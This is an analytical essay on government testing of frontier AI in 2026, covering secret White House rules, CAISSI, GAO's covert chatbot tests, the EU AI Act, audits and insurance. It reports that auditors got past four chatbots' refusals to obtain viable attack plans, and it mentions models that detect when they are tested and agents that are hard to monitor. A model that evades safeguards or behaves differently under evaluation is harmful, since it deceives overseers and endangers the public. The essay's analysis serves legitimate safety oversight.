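The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies, and says that, judging from leaks, the framework doesn't address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Independent researchers and allied governments therefore had no access to the rules given to the companies that the process is meant to check.

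CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued four federal bodies to get it. Among other things, the group wanted to know who took part, how officials chose the companies, and what legal authority they had for the reviews. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

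Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports, based on the government's index, that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions for it, covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. It is unclear from the index how much of the document is classified.

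### CAISSI's reports, money and independence

CAISSI used to publish some of its assessments. One compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. Any competent laboratory could have done most of that work. The report was useful because a government body with no stake in any of the models ran the tests and published the results under its own name.

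In June, soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

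The halt outlasted the two months Trump had allowed for creating the new process. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. In November, CAISSI was still not publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Scale AI did release one product of CAISSI's work in October, the DualChem chemistry benchmark.

The Associated Press also found that CAISSI receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That implies a budget of about $80m a year for UK AISI, whose £360m in funding would last about six years at that rate. Ten million dollars buys little frontier AI work. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 averaged about $10m every seven hours. If CAISSI had to pay for its own computing, 25 investigations like METR's $400,000 study of the Hugging Face break-in would use up its annual budget and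 leave nothing for salaries.

Testing is also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now have to examine every step the agent took, because checking only the result can miss a serious mistake. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

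CAISI had no permanent head in November, and its acting director also ran its parent institute, NIST. In April the White House abruptly asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials believed the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic. His replacement left after a few months. Losing two directors in a year will make it harder for the centre to keep experienced staff, and the first departure may discourage future directors from annoying the White House.

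The White House's influence has since become more direct. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials will change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it badly needs.

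The British institute is also close to political power. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and in the spring its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also one of the prime minister's advisers. This seems to have brought the institute attention without stopping it from publishing. The American arrangement is more worrying because CAISSI's findings are secret. If White House staff changed a published result, a developer or a researcher who knew the model might notice, but few people could notice a change to an unpublished one. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result.

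### How auditors tested four AI services in secret

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as ordinary users. They did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026.

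The investigators used two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two services to each. All four services refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each service in less than 12 hours. They checked this information by consulting experts, doing research and conducting surveillance, and found the plans largely viable.

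GAO's investigators assessed the chatbots' capabilities, whether the suggested targets were vulnerable, and how much damage an attack could cause. Checking the plans revealed mistakes that might not have been clear from the chatbots' answers alone. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one suggested date didn't match any scheduled event, and that some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

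The tests also can't show which service is safest. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons. Each service went through one scenario, so a difference between two services might come from the scenario, the investigator or luck.

Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO accepted that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. The time saved could matter a great deal to an attacker. But unlike the biology trial, GAO's tests had no comparison group of people working without AI, and GAO said that measuring the advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The tests therefore provide good evidence that safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of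 uplift.

OpenAI objected that GAO had not always distinguished what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. The company also repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Results from tests like GAO's can be out of date by the time they are published. At least five months passed between these tests and their publication, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards.

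These tests required no secret intelligence or special access, since anyone can open an account with the four services. Being part of the state helped GAO in other ways. It could keep developers from influencing the result by not asking for their help, and its official status probably made the companies more willing to respond in writing. It also works for Congress, so it was free of the White House's control over CAISSI. But covert tests of public products can't replace the access that UK AISI and CAISSI have negotiated, because GAO could not test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which are often the most important for judging a new danger.

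### How much should stay secret

The White House has argued that some details of its testing process need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. A spokesperson also said the government would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Critics reply that outsiders can't check a secret assessment. The Next Web argues that, although participation is officially voluntary, classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together act as a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

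The case for secrecy depends on what the government would be publishing, and is strongest for working methods of getting past safeguards. GAO withheld its prompts and techniques, and did not reveal which service had produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the report, told Cybernews that staff still had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). He thought that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

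Developers have a harder time fixing weaknesses when a government withholds its test methods from them as well as from the public. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, as Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports. A government can reduce this problem by briefing the developer privately, as UK AISI does. Private briefings help the developer fix the model, but they don't help outside researchers judge whether the test was fair.

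There is also a reasonable case for keeping test questions and exact thresholds secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case is weaker for overall results. When UK AISI published its Mythos findings, attackers learned little that Anthropic hadn't already announced, and they couldn't use the model anyway. Defenders got independent evidence that they needed to repair their systems quickly.

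Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of the process. A hacker gains nothing from knowing which law allows officials to review a model or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner. The partners' names might be more useful to someone who wanted to steal the model. The government treated both kinds of information alike by withholding all 60 pages. It may have legal grounds unrelated to attackers, such as protecting officials' private advice, but those grounds don't support the claim that secrecy makes the public safer.

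### Governments that cannot test for themselves

Most governments are much less able to assess these risks than Britain or the United States. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes of their own, according to The Star, but many other governments lack the technical knowledge and rely on companies to regulate themselves. Olivia Shen, who studies strategic technologies at the University of Sydney and helped organise a visit by Jade Leung to Australia, said governments were "losing pace every day".

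Access is as much of a problem as skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only one foreign government body, and companies elsewhere also had trouble getting it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that when Anthropic wanted to extend the preview to another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well. A foreign government may therefore depend on a private company and officials in Washington to let it examine a model that threatens its own networks.

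Such a government still has information that nobody else can easily get. Its officials may know which of the country's power stations run old software and which criminal groups have attacked its hospitals. But they can't use this information to assess a new model without knowing what the model can do. Published results from UK AISI and the work of independent evaluators help to fill this gap. Officials could also copy GAO's approach and test public chatbots themselves, perhaps in languages that foreign testers neglect. They can't use CAISI's unpublished assessments unless the American government shares them.

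## Whether government assessment would reduce the lag

A government assessment can reduce the lag only if it leads someone to do more safety research, fix a weakness, or hold a model back while safety methods catch up, because testing alone doesn't make a model safer or slow work on the next one. The British argument of 2023 went from the claim that safety was lagging to the conclusion that the state should carry out assessments, without showing that they would lead to any of these actions.

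The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised little about reducing the lag in CP 960. It said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any AI system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release models. It warned that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do or establish that its safeguards worked. The department hoped testing would help governments and companies make better decisions and give early warning of some of the worst risks.

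The department also gave the institute two jobs that could affect the lag more directly. It was to do safety research that companies and universities were neglecting, and it could pass on information that companies couldn't share because of competition law and trade secrets. A government could do much of this without testing new models.

### From a test result to a safety budget

A developer might spend too little on safety because it underestimates the danger. Take the earlier example of a measure that costs $10m and cuts the chance of a $10bn harm by half a percentage point, and suppose the developer believes that it cuts the chance by only a tenth as much. A government test could correct that belief. Whether the developer then buys the measure depends on how much of the harm it would bear:

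| What the developer believes | Gain if it bears 10% of the harm | Gain if it bears 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The measure cuts the risk by 0.05 points | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| The measure cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $5m | $15m |

The developer buys the measure only if it knows the true size of the risk and bears 30% of the harm. A test alone raises the developer's gain from buying it from $0.5m to $5m, still less than the cost. Stricter liability alone raises the gain to $1.5m. Assessment therefore helps most where another rule already makes the developer pay for the harm it causes.

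Published findings can provide some of that pressure. If a bad result would cost the developer $6m in sales, its gain from the measure rises from $5m to $11m even without a new law. But this pressure is weak for safeguards that mainly protect people who aren't customers. It also requires publication, so it has been largely unavailable in the United States since officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments.

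A fine or a condition on release can make a developer adopt a safety measure even if its customers are indifferent. Suppose the law requires a measure that would cost a developer $10m and gain it $5m, a net cost of $5m. The developer has a turnover of $20bn, and the maximum fine is 3% of that, or $600m. It will comply if it thinks there is more than about a 0.8% chance of having to pay the full fine. But if complying means a delay that would cost $1bn in profit, it would rather pay the fine, even if the fine were certain. To enforce the requirement in such cases, a government needs the power to keep the model off the market.

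That power also has the most direct effect on the result lag, because it can hold capabilities back until safety methods are ready. But it covers only release, so a developer could still use the model internally, where it might speed up development of the next one.

In a race, the developer also counts what it loses by being late. If delay costs it $8m, as in the earlier example, it would buy the measure only if it bore more than 36% of the harm, unless a common rule made its rivals wait too. Someone has to check that everyone is following such a rule, which is hard to do without an outside assessment. The assessor could be a private body, but only a government can make the rule binding on an unwilling company.

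Where safety research lags because rivals benefit from the findings, the remedy is public money. In the earlier example of a method for detecting deception, a developer that paid for the research alone lost $4m. A grant of slightly more than that, on condition that the developer share the method, would be enough to persuade it to do the research. Test results can help officials choose which research to fund, but so can advice from university researchers.

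Governments are also large customers and could refuse to buy models that fail a test. A proposed American framework included this condition, along with evaluations and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the framework's obligations, though they read like a list, had to come in a particular order and relied on prerequisites it did not state. For example, a ban on buying models that fail has no effect until someone has decided what counts as failing.

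### Who assesses and what can follow

The arrangements in force or under discussion differ more in their consequences than in their tests:

| Arrangement | Who assesses | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A government institute, with the developer's consent | Private advice to the developer and published findings |
| European Union's AI Act | The developer and outside experts, with the EU's AI Office able to run its own evaluation | Orders to reduce risk, fines, withdrawal or recall |
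| White House accord | A company team and an outside auditor | Repairs overseen by a committee of the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the developer | Whatever the developer decides |
| Federally funded research centres (proposed) | The centres, with government agencies making the final decision | A decision on whether a model counts as a covered frontier model |
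| Compulsory catastrophe insurance (proposed) | The insurer | A higher premium, conditions on cover or refusal to insure |

### European powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has the strongest powers of these. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

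The AI Act leaves most testing to developers and requires those with very capable models to use outside experts. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, may evaluate a model itself if it has not received enough information to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access to a model's source code. These powers rest on the state's authority rather than on secret intelligence.

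So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

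Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission could open investigations next.

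The weak point of the European system is that fines deter only companies that expect to be caught. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups noted that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Developers will come to take the threat of penalties less seriously if the Commission never goes beyond asking questions.

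### Audits that companies choose

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors but has no penalties. On 3 December officials met the six signatories to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

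It's too early to know how demanding the audits will be. The government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a method of testing, and the companies will develop standards among themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not settle who is qualified to audit a developer or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or limit the audit to minor risks and present the result as a general endorsement. Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but her criticism is sound, because two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

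State laws could give audits more force. Illinois is due to require them from 2028. California legislators have considered a public register of AI auditors, which would help people identify qualified ones. They have also considered SB 813, whose original 2025 version would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

That defence would give a developer a good reason to meet the certifier's standard, but it could discourage the developer from going further. The $10m measure saves a developer $15m if it bears 30% of the harm, so the developer buys it. If a certificate that doesn't require the measure cuts that share to 10%, the measure saves the developer only $5m, and it stops buying. An assessment can therefore reduce spending on safety if passing it lowers the developer's share of the harm too far.

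Existing law may matter more than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering whether current liability laws can hold them responsible for harm, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force is due to report by about the start of February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If courts made developers pay for more of the harm they cause, audits would have more effect, because ignoring an auditor's warning could become evidence of negligence.

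Anthropic pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in the company. Evaluators who work at a developer every day can see unreleased models and follow an incident as it unfolds, which METR could not do in its six days at OpenAI. This should improve the evidence, particularly on loss of control. But it doesn't change what the developer gains or loses by acting on the evidence, and a developer that dislikes the findings could end the arrangement unless a contract or law prevents it.

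### Research centres between developers and the government

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research centres as outside assessors of frontier models, so that testing is separate from both the developers and the agency that sets the standard. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres would examine the models, and government agencies would make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services for federal use.

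These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department.

This would give the classified tests for cyber attack the second opinion they lack, without making secrets public. But the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department wants to use the most capable models itself, and it includes the National Security Agency, whose standard the centres would be checking. A centre might give convenient answers to a sponsor that controls its budget, even if the sponsor didn't ask for them.

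The proposal would also do little to reduce the lag by itself. It would make the government more likely to identify dangerous models correctly, but taking part would still be voluntary, and a model that met the threshold would be subject to a period of government access rather than a requirement to be safe.

### Insurance as an alternative assessor

An insurer has a financial reason to assess a developer carefully, because the insurer pays if something goes wrong. Trout lists ways insurers in other industries have reduced harm, such as auditing their customers, enforcing safety codes and paying for safety research. Insurers have also done badly, for instance by underpricing risks to win business or by encouraging customers to follow procedures that protected against lawsuits without making anyone safer.

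Insurance can make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Suppose a developer that bears 30% of the harm in the $10m example insures all of it. It then gains from the safety measure only if its premium falls. If the insurer can verify the measure and lowers the premium by the $15m it expects to save, the developer has the same incentive as before. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the measure, it has no reason to lower the premium, and the developer gains nothing.

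Compulsory insurance can help most where a developer couldn't pay for the damage it caused. A safety measure that cut the chance of a $10bn harm by half a percentage point would save a company worth $500m only $2.5m on average, even if it were fully liable, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the company had to carry $3bn of cover from an insurer that checked its precautions, the same measure would save the insurer $15m on average, which the insurer could pass on through a lower premium.

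Trout doubts that this will happen without government action. He favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, with a specialised insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. He would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. A mutual would also have a reason to fund safety research that helped every member, because it would pay for accidents at any of them.

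Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already has a certification scheme. Desai reports that the company has partnered with the professional body for American accountants to offer a combined audit and technical test of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Regular retesting suits models that change after release. But according to Trout's analysis, insurers can contribute most on catastrophes that harm third parties, which are also the hardest risks to price.

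### Too much reassurance and too little effort

A government test may reassure people more than it should. The department sensibly refused in 2023 to call any system safe, but a developer can still tell customers that the government tested its model, and few will ask what the test covered. Models that can recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

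Developers might also do less testing of their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in ten has a serious hidden fault, that the developer's testing catches half of these faults, and that a government test catches 60% of those that remain:

- With only the developer's testing, 5% of models go out with a fault.
- With both, 2% do.
- If the developer stops testing because the government has started, 4% do.

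Government testing still helps in the last case, but loses most of its benefit. If it caught only 40% of faults, 6% of models would be released with a fault, and the public would be worse off than before the government got involved. An official test can therefore do harm if it is weaker than the private effort it replaces.

The European approach reduces this danger by making developers responsible for testing and giving the state the job of checking. A government could also publish the limits of each test beside its results. Testing also uses scarce people, a third problem that neither step addresses. By the estimates given earlier, only about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. A government that hires a hundred of them as testers might increase total spending on safety while leaving fewer people to work on the problems that nobody knows how to solve.

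Waiting for better tests is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. This dilemma is a reason for rules that governments can revise as methods improve, but it doesn't justify treating a weak test as a strong one in the meantime.

### When the state is in the race

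Governments usually care more than developers about harm to the public, and the case for state assessment depends on this. But governments also compete with each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how many American officials and executives have come to see AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

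A state in this position faces much the same choice as a developer. Suppose a quarter of the $10bn harm would fall on its own citizens and it gives no weight to anyone else's. The $10m safety measure is then worth $12.5m to the state, which would require it. But if the measure would also lose the state three months' lead to a rival state, and it values that lead at $8m, the total cost is $18m and it wouldn't require the measure. A government is likely to bear more of the harm than a single company, but foreigners can't vote it out, and no court can make it compensate them.

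Competition between states could also worsen the conflict of interest officials face when they assess models they want to use. Officials might choose an easy test, keep an unwelcome result secret, or use what they learn to exploit the model's abilities rather than limit them.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. The state might lose, since at most one country can come first. The race could also make war more likely by speeding up automated warfare and creating fear that the balance of power is about to shift. And a system that escapes human control could harm the country that built it along with everyone else. They think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could provoke China into racing by hurrying to get there first.

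They therefore want the United States to work on safety both on its own and with other countries. Some of that work, such as funding research that anyone can use, slows development very little. Slowing down alone is harder to justify, since a lab that did so in Gan's model achieved only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. A country that stopped alone might do somewhat better if it had most of the leading developers, but its rivals could still catch up.

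### Agreements and shared tests

Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country has less reason to hurry if it can see its rivals slowing down too. States could therefore restrain each other by sharing assessments, though governments keep far more secrets than companies do.

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods, and could save smaller countries from building every test themselves. But this example is little evidence of whether rivals would test models together, since Britain and the United States are allies that already share intelligence.

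The International AI Safety Report has brought rival countries closer together. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the United Kingdom, nominated experts to advise on it. But the report summarises published evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It doesn't involve testing unreleased models, and countries don't have to act on its findings.

Rival states would probably find loss of control the easiest danger to test for jointly. Assessing it requires few state secrets, and neither side benefits from a model that deceives its own operators. The states could agree on tests, run them on their own models and let the other side's experts watch. Joint tests for cyber attack would be much harder, because a realistic test might reveal which weaknesses each side knew about.

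In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would make one more likely. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, says Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, expected an agreement to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The civil society groups behind the open letter want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

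A state could submit one model to any such body and pass every joint test while training a more capable one in secret. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of their capabilities are often wrong. Inspectors would therefore also need a way to check how states use their large data centres, which are harder to hide than the models inside them.
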